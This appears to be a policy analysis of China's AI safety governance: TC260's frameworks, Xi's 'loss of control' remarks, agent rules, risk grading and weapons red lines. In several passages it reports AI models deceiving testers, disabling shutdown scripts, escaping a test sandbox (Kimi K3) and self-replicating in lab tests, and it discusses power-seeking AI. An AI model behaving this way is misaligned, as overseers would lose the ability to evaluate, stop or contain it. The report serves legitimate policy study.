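| White paper on AI agent safety, 2025 | An agent that leaves its set course, with unpredictable physical results | Tsinghua CISS |
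| Regulator's guidelines on agents, May 2026 | An agent in operation; the risk stands beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities | The Straits Times |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | One robot or vehicle in a group, whose failure spreads to the rest | TC260 |

The weapons entry differs from the others because it concerns losing control of dangerous knowledge, which can happen even if the AI obeys its user perfectly. The May 2026 guidelines are the most practical of these texts. Under them, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users keep the final decision about an agent's autonomous choices.

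### From an ambassador to the president

Chinese officials were warning about loss of control abroad before the Framework appeared. In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun asked the Security Council for a stop button and warned against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse". He was referring to AI technology as a whole, so the remark is closer to the far scenario than to a faulty agent, though he did not describe how control would be lost. The stop button was a concrete requirement, but later speeches by more senior figures do not repeat it.

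At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI development to driving a car, arguing that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In this comparison, safety is a condition for rapid development. The comparison also implies that humans remain in control, so it leaves out the harder problem of an AI system that does not respond to attempts to stop it.

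A year later, on 30 January 2026, Xi used the word *shikong* at a study session on future industries held by the Political Bureau, the Party's top leadership body. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation from a Washington think tank, notes that an outside expert normally leads a discussion at these sessions and that the choice of topic can signal the leaders' priorities. In the published text of the speech, Xi (2026) called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to deal in advance with "technology out of control" (技术失控), ethical failures and misuse of data. He also wanted industries to be both free to grow and well managed.

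The phrase covers new technologies in general, and the passage does not single out AI. The risk it names is one of three listed in the last of five points. Still, Xi had called for nearly the same remedies for AI in April 2025, and he called for them again in July 2026.

That January the far scenario also appeared in an interview in the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026). The interviewer, Peng Fei, said that the effects of a superintelligent AI going out of control would cross national borders, and asked how countries could avoid blind competition that led there. The scientist Zeng Yi replied that present methods of training AI on human feedback would very probably fail for superintelligence, and that it would be better to slow down a little and make the foundations safe. Peng's question shows that editors at an official paper were comfortable with "out of control" in its most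 alarming sense. Zeng's advice to slow down was his opinion as a scientist.

Xi used the word in connection with AI in his speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the second of four main points, on safety, he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI and to build laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Except for the laws, these are the January remedies. Later that summer a Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times.

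The call to "forestall loss of control" comes separately, near the end. In the official English it follows a remark about AI's staggering speed and a request for precise and effective oversight. In that sentence, the development of AI might run out of control, and the immediate remedy is better governance. Xi did not describe an AI that seeks power, though TC260 had done so twice by then. He also compared AI to a horse, saying that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability", provided that laws and ethical principles keep it safe.

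State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article on 13 September, the day before the third Framework came out. According to Reuters, Chen warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Chen's worry is that foreigners will use powerful tools or fail to restrain them. This belongs to the "security" side of *anquan*, and Reuters quotes nothing from the article about AI escaping human control. Reports that group Chen's article with Xi's speech under loss of control combine two separate worries.

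### What Xi meant

Specialists who commented on the July speech disagree about how much changed. In a DigiChina forum, Arcesati said it contained Xi's "first known mention" of loss of control specific to AI. She thought his wording could indicate a stronger worry that AI systems might behave unpredictably. The words "inherent and secondary" suggested to her that he might be thinking of flaws in model design, but she found no clear sign of worry about alignment.

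In 2026 the head of the Party and state used the word about AI himself, in public, for the first time. The idea was older, since Zhang Jun had made his remarks three years earlier and was more exact about the means, and TC260 had published its scenario in 2024. The leader's use of the word has practical effects because lower bodies in the Chinese system take up his phrases.

TC260 did so within two months. The third Framework opens with a sentence from Xi's speech, refers to his four questions of the times and repeats his list of legal and technical measures in its fifth principle. That principle is therefore the closest thing to an official explanation of "forestall loss of control", and it puts agents' behaviour first. The regulator's guidelines in May had already used "operational loss of control" in the same way. On this evidence, Xi's phrase most likely means in practice that officials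 should stop agents from misbehaving and have systems ready for when they do.

Xi may still have meant AI escaping human control. His term "secondary risks" comes from the Framework, where it includes that risk, and the committee that repeated his words also wrote the preface on recursive self-improvement. He could have named only faulty agents, but he chose a term broad enough for both, whether deliberately or because the difference did not seem important in a speech to foreign guests.

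Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in July. Lu writes that in leaders' earlier speeches, safety usually came last or got a brief mention beside other topics. This time it came earlier and in more detail, and Xi had also given AI safety more attention at a national science conference a few days before. Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models, because officials could regard the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while those models lagged. Lu leaves open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

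The order of the speech partly supports Lu's explanation. Safety is the second of four points and gets a full paragraph, although that paragraph ends by opposing countries that stretch the concept of national security too far. TC260's list of disobedient models and the Kimi K3 incident a few weeks after the speech also fit the explanation. However, Lu compares the speech with earlier speeches by leaders, and Ding had already made brakes a central image eighteen months before, so the shift looks sharpest in Xi's own language.

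In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted tighter regulation, most likely more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. If regulators make such tests compulsory and include tests for resistance to shutdown, Lu's reading will look much stronger. The May guidelines and the third Framework cover the right subjects, but a framework without legal force cannot compel a company to hold back a model.

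Others think that the control at stake is political. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. Sheehan and Singer similarly listed among the Party's fears that AI could "escape human—and therefore the party's—control". Concern about human control is compatible with concern about Party control, since an AI that nobody can command would not obey the Party either. But an obedient model that spreads banned speech threatens only the Party. Political control also cannot explain everything in the third Framework, because a model that fakes a poor test result or disables its shutdown script would alarm any government.

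CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers largely see frontier AI as a powerful technology they can govern, while Americans debate whether it could threaten humanity. This reading fits most of the official texts. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response all depend on officials having time to notice a problem and the means to correct it. These measures suit the near scenario well, but they are a weaker answer to the sudden leap that TC260 described in 2025, which might leave little time to notice or correct a problem.

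In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), which went further than any of these texts. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. This comes close to filling the gap Arcesati found in July, because it describes a failure of alignment.

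The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers the warning the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The translation matters little, since the sentence refers to divergent goals and a threat to survival under either reading. The doubt about policy is more serious, because the warning is one sentence in a long essay that does not call for slowing down, and the same paragraph also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

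*Qiushi*'s website repeated the whole paragraph in a digest on 27 November, so it is unlikely to have been an editorial slip. But an essay in a Party journal is not a request to other governments. The journal published an earlier essay on the subject, Wen Ping (2026), two days before Xi's speech, and this is probably the one Arcesati had in mind. Its title, which states that technology should always be a human tool, is closer to the official line. Xi likewise called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" in Shanghai. A tool can break or be misused, but it does not develop its own goals. No Chinese leader has yet said in an international speech that AI might do so.

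## How China presents its domestic safety framework abroad

TC260 tied its safety framework to Chinese diplomacy from the start. In the first version, from September 2024, the committee wrote that it had drawn up the document "to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative", which Xi had presented to other countries eleven months earlier. It hoped to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. Chinese leaders have since used the committee's terms in speeches to foreign audiences, and the committee has then adopted wording from those speeches.

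### Phrases that travel

In 2024 TC260 adopted the Initiative's formula of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and its equal emphasis on development and security. In July 2025 the Global AI Governance Action Plan in turn called on all parties to build a widely recognised "safety governance framework" (安全治理框架), a phrase that also appears in the title of TC260's document. The plan did not name that document, so a foreign government could support the call without endorsing a Chinese text. But China already had a finished framework with an English version, and TC260 issued the second edition within two months.

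In July 2026, Xi asked his foreign guests to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", which are TC260's own categories. Wen Yuheng, a law professor whose interview on the framework's third version appeared in China Daily, dates the category of secondary risks to the 2025 edition.

In September 2026 the committee borrowed from Xi in return, opening the Framework's third version with his sentence about AI innovation entering an unprecedentedly active period, word for word as People's Daily (2026) printed it. TC260 also wrote that it was seeking the "correct answers" to Xi's four questions of the times. In the English version given by the state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Gu, 2026), Xi asked how humans should live with machines that think, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how to include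 everyone as the divide widens. None of these questions is explicitly about AI escaping control, though the second comes close. The preface no longer mentions the 2023 Initiative, and TC260 now presents the Framework as a response to Xi's speech instead.

The table shows the shared wording side by side. The first phrase goes back to a domestic text, the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which the expert committee behind the 2019 principles issued in September 2021.

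| Wording | In texts for foreign audiences | In texts for China | Where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "always" under human control | Ethics paper, 2022; Initiative, 2023; Xi, July 2026 | Ethical Norms, 2021; Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | At home |
| A governance framework with broad consensus | Initiative, 2023; Action Plan, 2025 | Framework 3.0 | Abroad |
| Inherent and secondary risks | Xi, July 2026 | Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | At home |
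| Technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Xi, July 2026 | Xi to the Political Bureau, April 2025; Framework 3.0 | At home |
| Stronger risk awareness, with AI "secure and controllable" | Xi, July 2026 | Framework 3.0, as a guiding principle | Abroad |

The list in the fourth row had been an instruction to Chinese officials for more than a year before foreign guests heard it in Shanghai as a proposal to all countries. Xi gave it to the Political Bureau in April 2025, and the Cyberspace Administration quoted it in May 2026 to explain its new rules on AI agents. TC260 was therefore not adapting a diplomatic formula for domestic use when it included the list in the third Framework.

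The committee's plans for international cooperation also became more specific. In 2024 it advocated "establishing open platforms" without naming any. In 2026 it named WAICO as an authoritative and open platform for aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Those three items also closely follow Xi's April 2025 remarks. Naming WAICO does not give the Framework any force outside China, because the WAICO treaty, as Magliveras reads it, does not require anyone to test a model.

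### What the supervision system contains

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the reform agenda for several years. Its resolution promised to establish an AI safety supervision system (人工智能安全监管制度). The promise is a single clause in a passage on public safety that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity, and the Committee did not define the system. Regulators have built it from filing, testing, labelling and standards, some of which predate the plenum.

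Filing has the most legal force. Under interim measures on generative AI in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. By October 2026, Beijing alone had 259 large models on file and 195 registered AI products, Sun Mingyuan (2026) reported in Science and Technology Daily. In that year's campaign against abuses of AI, the city also acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and deleted 92,800 items of illegal information. These figures show that the system is operating, but the enforcement figures cover only accounts, apps and content. Sun's report gives no figure for models that regulators held back because of dangerous capabilities.

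Since September 2025, providers have also had to mark AI-generated content with a visible label for people and a hidden one that software can read.

Companies must assess a service's security before filing, but the binding rules have mostly been concerned with content, as Sheehan and Singer pointed out. The regular tests for loss of control that TC260 added in 2025 are part of the Framework, which is voluntary. Wen calls the Framework "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may follow when they manage AI products, so companies that expect an inspection have some reason to consult it.

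Standards also vary in whether they are binding. The market regulator is coordinating 146 national AI standards projects, according to Zhu Yanran (2026) of the business outlet Yicai. They include the first national series on how AI agents identify and work with one another, published in June 2026, which covers identity codes, descriptions of agents' abilities, and tool use. Ma Aiping of Science and Technology Daily notes that the series consists of "guiding technical documents", a voluntary class of Chinese standard.

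Regulators are extending the binding part of the domestic framework. A new national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for the assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and services that imitate human companions, according to the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (2026) in Legal Daily. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 also calls for faster work on AI law, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

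Chinese officials say much less about how the domestic system works when they speak abroad. At the UN, Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry mentioned research into broader AI legislation, which does not yet exist. In 2025, China sent a UN commission four diplomatic texts but left out both the Framework and the binding rules. In his Shanghai speech, Xi recast the domestic system as general advice that every country should build laws and systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response.

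State media take a different approach and start from industrial strength. Chen and Gu open their section on building "a solid foundation for governance through strength at home" with the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. The same model bypassed a British test sandbox that month.

### AI agents, from May to July 2026

Within ten weeks, China produced a domestic policy and then an international one on AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Cyberspace Administration led both.

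On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued domestic guidelines on AI agents. In Sinocism's translation, the agencies made safety, reliability and trustworthiness "bottom-line requirements" and sought to guard against systemic risks. They planned tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from "non-compliant agent behavior", and backed mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

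In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China warned that agents' autonomy and broad permissions could lead to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". The officials giving this warning were also under orders to spread agents quickly. The same answer cited the State Council's target that more than 70 percent of users should adopt agents and similar products by 2027, and the State Council had set a target of more than 90 percent for 2030.

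The international text followed on 17 July at the World AI Conference, where the Cyberspace Administration, "together with relevant parties", presented a Global Cooperation Initiative on mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability of agents, Xinhua reported. Yicai printed all ten points in Chinese, which allows a close comparison.

| Subject | Domestic guidelines, May 2026 | International initiative, July 2026 |
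|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Named as a risk | Absent |
| Means of intervention | Detect, intervene, block, recover | Absent |
| Human decision | Users keep the final decision on agents' autonomous choices | Absent |
| Limits | Clear "bottom lines and red lines" | A safety bottom line and a red line of human dignity |
| Standards | National, some of them mandatory | International, open and non-discriminatory |
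| Fields of use | Research, industry, consumption, welfare, social governance | The same five, with climate, public health, education and poverty as priorities |

The fields of use changed least between the domestic framework and the initiative. Both list the same five in the same order, including "boosting consumption" (提振消费), a goal of China's domestic economic policy, even though the initiative is addressed to the whole world. The five date back to the State Council's 2025 AI Plus policy, whose sixth field was global cooperation. The initiative appears to apply that sixth field to agents while keeping the other five.

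The remaining safety material is in the initiative's sixth point. There the Cyberspace Administration called for a safety governance framework covering an agent's whole life cycle, attention to agents' effects on cybersecurity, and responsible release and use. The Chinese text contains neither *shikong* (失控, loss of control) nor the ordinary word for risk, 风险, and it does not mention human control or stopping an agent. In the first point, the regulator wanted groups of agents to progress from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous collaboration" (从"可控交互"向"自主协同"). This is engineers' language, and "controllable" probably means that agents exchange messages under preset rules. Even so, it is odd to present controllable interaction as a stage that agents should move beyond.

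The omissions can fairly be defended. The initiative covers how agents recognise and communicate with one another, so it is reasonable that it lacks a full safety code. Foreign delegates also heard about human control elsewhere at the conference. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Xi, speaking there on the same day, stressed always keeping AI under human control.

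But connecting agents allows one agent's failure to spread. Ou Zhonghong, a computer scientist at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told China Central Television (2026) the day after the launch that a malicious agent that gets into a network can pass false information and forbidden commands along it, and so reach factory lines, hospitals and financial platforms. Nine days before the launch, Economic Daily (2026) had quoted Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, as saying that the risk from agents had widened from "technical failure" to "loss of control of decisions". The term "loss of control" was therefore already in use in China, and it was relevant to connecting agents.

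China Central Television also said the initiative included principles of verified identity, traceable behaviour and clear responsibility. Only verified identity has a counterpart in the ten points, where the regulator asks countries to invest in identity technology. Traceability comes from China's domestic standards, which Zhu describes as making agents trustworthy, manageable and traceable. A viewer would think China had proposed these standards internationally, though it has so far only recommended them to its own companies.

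"Mutual trust" in the initiative mostly means that agents can verify each other's identities. This helps against impostors, but it would not help with an agent that has a valid identity code and ignores an order to stop.

In November 2026, 20 organisations launched a self-discipline pledge on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. They included Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to Cui Shuang (2026) in Science and Technology Daily. The organisations promised risk assessment, monitoring and circuit breakers against unauthorised operations, privacy leaks and "even behavioural loss of control", the same three dangers that the regulator had named in May. Zhu Dianjun, a vice president of Tencent, told Cui that the company's staff can monitor, interrupt and halt its agents. The ability to halt agents is therefore a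 company practice and part of a voluntary pledge, but the government's own proposal to other countries on agents does not include it.

Neither the initiative nor the pledge is legally binding. The CADE Project's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* describes the initiative as an invitation to governments, companies and researchers to help develop common standards. The state's firmest action on agents that spring concerned ownership. According to China Policy, just over two weeks before the May guidelines, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to unwind it.

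### Whether other countries could copy it

Chinese officials and state media present these arrangements as useful to others. At a July 2026 meeting on the agent standards, Gan Xiaobin of the industry ministry spoke of contributing a "Chinese solution" to the global agent ecosystem, Xinhua reported. Ma and Zhang wrote that experts in China and abroad praised Chinese governance solutions for helping other countries with common challenges. Wen said, more modestly, that major countries should draw on each other's practices.

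The claim has some basis. China runs compulsory filing and labelling on a large scale and has revised its risk framework every year since 2024, which few governments have done. A ministry in a poorer country could take the English text of the Framework, choose the risks that matter locally and have a working list within weeks. Because the document is not binding, adapting it has no diplomatic downside. Ministries also have other texts to choose from. A note on a University of Hong Kong website contrasts China's top-down guidelines on agents, which set priorities for 19 uses, with the bottom-up framework that Singapore published in January 2026.

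The main reply comes from Lu, who argues that China places only "modest requirements" on foundation models. The design of the filing rules supports this view. They apply when a company offers a service to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that is still being tested in a laboratory or one that a company offers only to users abroad. Yet a model can deceive its testers or break out of a sandbox before any service launches. In 2024 TC260 suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, which would come much closer to addressing frontier risk, but the Framework that contains this suggestion is voluntary.

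The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing research bodies that represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It does not test frontier models itself, although several of its members do.

In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues also wrote that engagement abroad had yet to produce substantive safety policy at home, especially rigorous evaluation of Chinese frontier models. Regulators have since made some progress. The planned filing of agents would cover systems that can act on their own, and Beijing's city government is exploring graded supervision of agents. Both approaches are based on the type of product and how people use it. Neither yet requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities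 and withhold any that fail.

How much this weakens the claim depends on which country is copying the Chinese system. A country that only uses AI made elsewhere can enforce rules on labels, filing and takedowns, and has no frontier developers to place heavier duties on, so the Chinese system offers most of what it could apply. The duties missing from that system matter in the few countries whose companies train the most capable models, including China.

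## Catastrophic risk, red lines and forbidden uses

A government can warn that AI might kill large numbers of people without forbidding anyone to build the AI in question. Chinese writers have separate terms for the warning and the ban, and a third that lies between them:

- A catastrophic risk (灾难性风险, *zainanxing fengxian*) is a disaster that somebody names as possible.
- A bottom line (底线, *dixian*) is a minimum that everyone has to keep, such as "AI stays under human control".
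- A red line (红线, *hongxian*) marks a capability that no AI may have, or a use that nobody may make of it.

Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Officials who speak of catastrophic risk are pointing out that such a model might exist. A bottom line requires that the public come to no harm but lets the developer choose how to ensure this, perhaps with filters and logs. A red line forbids the developer to release the model, or to build it, however good the filters are.

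Chinese officials use the term "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) for preparing for the worst case. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, applied it to AI using the image of an AI "Chernobyl accident". Under Weng's scheme, developers would make algorithms and data flows transparent so that investigators can assign responsibility after an accident. They would also set safety thresholds, plan for worst cases, build in redundancy, and avoid passing harm, such as heavy energy use, to later generations. The thresholds could work as red lines, but the other measures concern how to run AI properly.

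### What official texts draw for advanced AI

China's official term for the minimum safety requirement on advanced AI is "bottom line". In the official English that MIRI quotes, Xi asked countries in July 2026 to "strengthen the line of security", which could suggest a boundary that AI must not cross. TC260's third AI Safety Governance Framework repeats the sentence almost word for word, using the Chinese phrase 筑牢安全底线, "build a solid safety bottom line". The sentence ends by stating the minimum, which is that AI always remain under human control.

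The Framework's first principle also calls for strict observance of the safety bottom line and timely measures against the dangers it lists, including threats to human survival. Such measures could include a ban, but the committee does not mention one. Under the same principle, regulators should be tolerant towards research and leave room for mistakes.

TC260 aims to "actively research" consensus guidelines for dealing with "catastrophic risk" from AI. This aim is one clause in a long sentence that also makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The committee does not say which catastrophes it means, who should agree on the guidelines or by when. Still, it treats catastrophe as a subject that needs its own rules, which neither the 2023 Initiative nor Xi's speech does.

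Official texts also use "red line", but for other things. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents call for clear bottom lines and red lines, and the July initiative on agents has a red line of human dignity. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese-language Canadian news site's repost of a September state television interview, quotes the interviewer as saying that the third Framework had drawn red lines on downloading and using open-source models. Asked how to balance safety and development, the law professor Wen Yuheng replied that safety measures should rise and fall with the level of risk. That is how a regulator manages a risk, whereas a red line would apply however useful the model was.

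The nearest thing to a capability red line is in the second Framework, from 2025. Sheehan and Singer quote a countermeasure recommending that developers "ensure exclusion of sensitive data" in fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A model that never saw such data should be worse at helping a terrorist. But the recommendation is not binding, and it covers training data rather than what the finished model can do. A developer could remove the data and still release, without testing it, a model that had worked out much of the knowledge from ordinary chemistry.

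### Grading risks

Chinese policy relies mainly on sorting AI by degree of risk. In the 2023 Initiative, China proposed "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and management by tier and category, but named no levels. The 2024 capacity-building plan supported "global, interoperable" risk assessment, according to *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter on Chinese policy from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

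The domestic Framework took a year to acquire a scale. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's note on the first version, pointed out that TC260 only sorted risks by kind. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, has four levels, of which the highest is "unacceptable". TC260 added grades in 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five:

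1. Low risk
2. Moderate risk
3. Considerable risk
4. Major risk
5. Extremely serious risk

The grade depends on the scenario in which the AI is used, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. The third version keeps an appendix on grading and names the same three criteria in its second principle. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on China National Radio's website (央广网), the new version puts more emphasis on matching measures to the grade.

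The top level of the EU law's risk scale, "unacceptable", means a practice is illegal, while the top level of the Chinese scale, "extremely serious", describes how bad the harm could be. SESEC explains the Chinese grades as a way to target safety measures. However, the EU ban covers uses such as social scoring, so it does not forbid dangerous capabilities in frontier models either.

Two of the three Chinese criteria measure use, so a model still in the laboratory, with no application scenario and almost no scale, could receive a modest grade however capable it was. The filing rules have the same weakness. Sheehan and Singer called the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and noted that its drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt it. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard. A detailed standard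 could correct the weakness by giving more weight to intelligence.

Grades also require tests, and Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration told state television that there was still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safety guardrails. An official at a research academy said the intended system would combine self-assessment by companies, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

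In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI incidents. Their four severity levels give some idea of what Chinese officials regard as the worst case. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the top level, and mass leakage of sensitive personal data as an example of the second. The guidelines tell companies to suspend a service or retrain a model when necessary and to notify regulators. They do not mention loss of control.

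In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that loss of control over very advanced AI was rated a "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation. This method would delay prioritizing any catastrophe until it looked likely, which is reasonable for allocating a budget but works poorly if the warning comes late.

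CAICT applied its ratings to 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts who asked the models to write attack code got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts. A high rating does not oblige a developer to withdraw the model.

CAICT gave frontier risks more attention in February 2026, when it released a new safety benchmark covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In September 2026 TC260 described models that deceive their testers as a present problem, which makes the low likelihood CAICT had assumed ten months earlier look out of date.

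### Nuclear weapons

China's firmest commitment concerns AI and nuclear weapons. When Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI describes this as public agreement that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts it more strongly in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), stating that only humans "will hold nuclear launch authority".

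The two presidents' statement is narrower than either paraphrase suggests, because it covers only the decision to use the weapons. It does not cover an AI system that analyses radar signals, estimates whether an attack is under way and recommends a response, though a president with ten minutes to act might depend on that system completely. The statement also does not define human control, has no means of verification and is not backed by a treaty. It is still a red line in one respect, because it makes no exception for systems that have passed enough tests.

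### Autonomous weapons

Chinese diplomats also speak in absolute terms about autonomous weapons. In 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council that the world must "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur". Concordia AI reported that in September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the council that AI must stay under human control at all times, and urged major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

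How much this forbids depends on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks on such weapons that it favoured a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous ones. It limited the proposed ban to use, leaving out development. In a working paper that year, it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
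- nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what humans expect.

Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics in China's 2018 description. A drone that searches an area, chooses a person by itself and fires would be engaged in "autonomous machine killing" in the ordinary meaning of Zhang's words, but it falls outside the 2018 description if an officer can recall it at any time. In 2022 China made this distinction explicit in another paper, which divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the five characteristics, and "acceptable" ones, which humans can suspend at any time and which comply with the laws of war.

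There is a sensible reason to define the category narrowly, since states already use missile defences that select targets faster than a person could, and few would sign a ban that included them. But if the definition covers only weapons that cannot be stopped, the red line is close to the minimum of human control that China requires of AI in general, and a military can comply by adding a stop function.

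The Chinese government's November 2025 arms control white paper keeps to the same position. Concordia AI's summary mentions human control of weapon systems, "safe, reliable and controllable" military applications and opposition to an arms race. The white paper also warns of catastrophic risk, describing the dangers of combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with civilian and military applications) as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI thinks this is the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight the danger, but found no matching warning in the sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues.

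China belongs to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, and those bans apply whether or not somebody uses AI. Making a nerve agent is therefore already illegal, but no Chinese official text forbids a model that can explain how to make one.

### Summits and votes

The record on military AI outside the Geneva talks is mixed. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, separate from the AI safety summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. All the summit texts below are non-binding.

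| Date | Text | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to Action, The Hague | Endorsed it |
| December 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Did not endorse it; about 60 countries did |
| December 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain | Voted in favour |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña, Spain | Did not endorse it; 35 of 85 countries did |

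The Hague text was a general appeal for responsible use. The two that China declined gave more detail on how armed forces should apply such principles. This pattern fits a government that accepts general principles but resists detailed ones. However, five decisions are too few to prove it, and the United States did not endorse the 2026 text either.

China's abstention on the 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons is weak evidence of its position on a ban, because the resolution did not propose one. It mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect countries' views on these weapons, and 152 states voted for it. China has long preferred to discuss them in the Geneva talks, where decisions need consensus, so any participant can block a text.

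China has accepted one broad ban on civilian uses of AI. In November 2021, it and the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation is not legally binding, and human rights organisations have documented mass surveillance in China, particularly in Xinjiang. A government's agreement to a red line in a UN document is therefore weak evidence that it will respect that line.

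### Red lines drawn by scientists

The most precise red lines come from outside government. In March 2024, Chinese and foreign scientists issued a consensus statement on red lines at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its signers included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, along with Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook. The statement lists five things that no AI system should do, and Chinese officials have since described all five as risks.

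| Line in the Beijing statement | Closest official Chinese wording on AI |
|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Recursive self-improvement "needs attention and vigilance" (Framework 3.0) |
| Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | A future AI might seek power (Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0) |
| Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | Exclude sensitive weapons data from training (Framework 2.0) |
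| Carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own | Autonomous cyberattack is a threat to manage (Framework 3.0) |
| Consistently mislead designers or regulators about its dangers | Deceiving evaluators is an inherent risk of models (Framework 3.0) |

The scientists and TC260 have much the same dangers in mind but differ on how to respond. The scientists wanted governments to register models above certain capability or computing thresholds, and developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

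Some lines are hard to apply. "Unduly" leaves room for argument about how much influence an AI agent may gain while running a business, and a model that improves itself with routine human approval would not violate the first line. Others are easier to measure. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested whether AI agents would copy themselves when a system came under heavy load or when they were about to lose computing resources. More than half of 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to Concordia AI. The result shows that a regulator could check for this behaviour, though a tendency in a constructed test is not the same as spreading across the internet.

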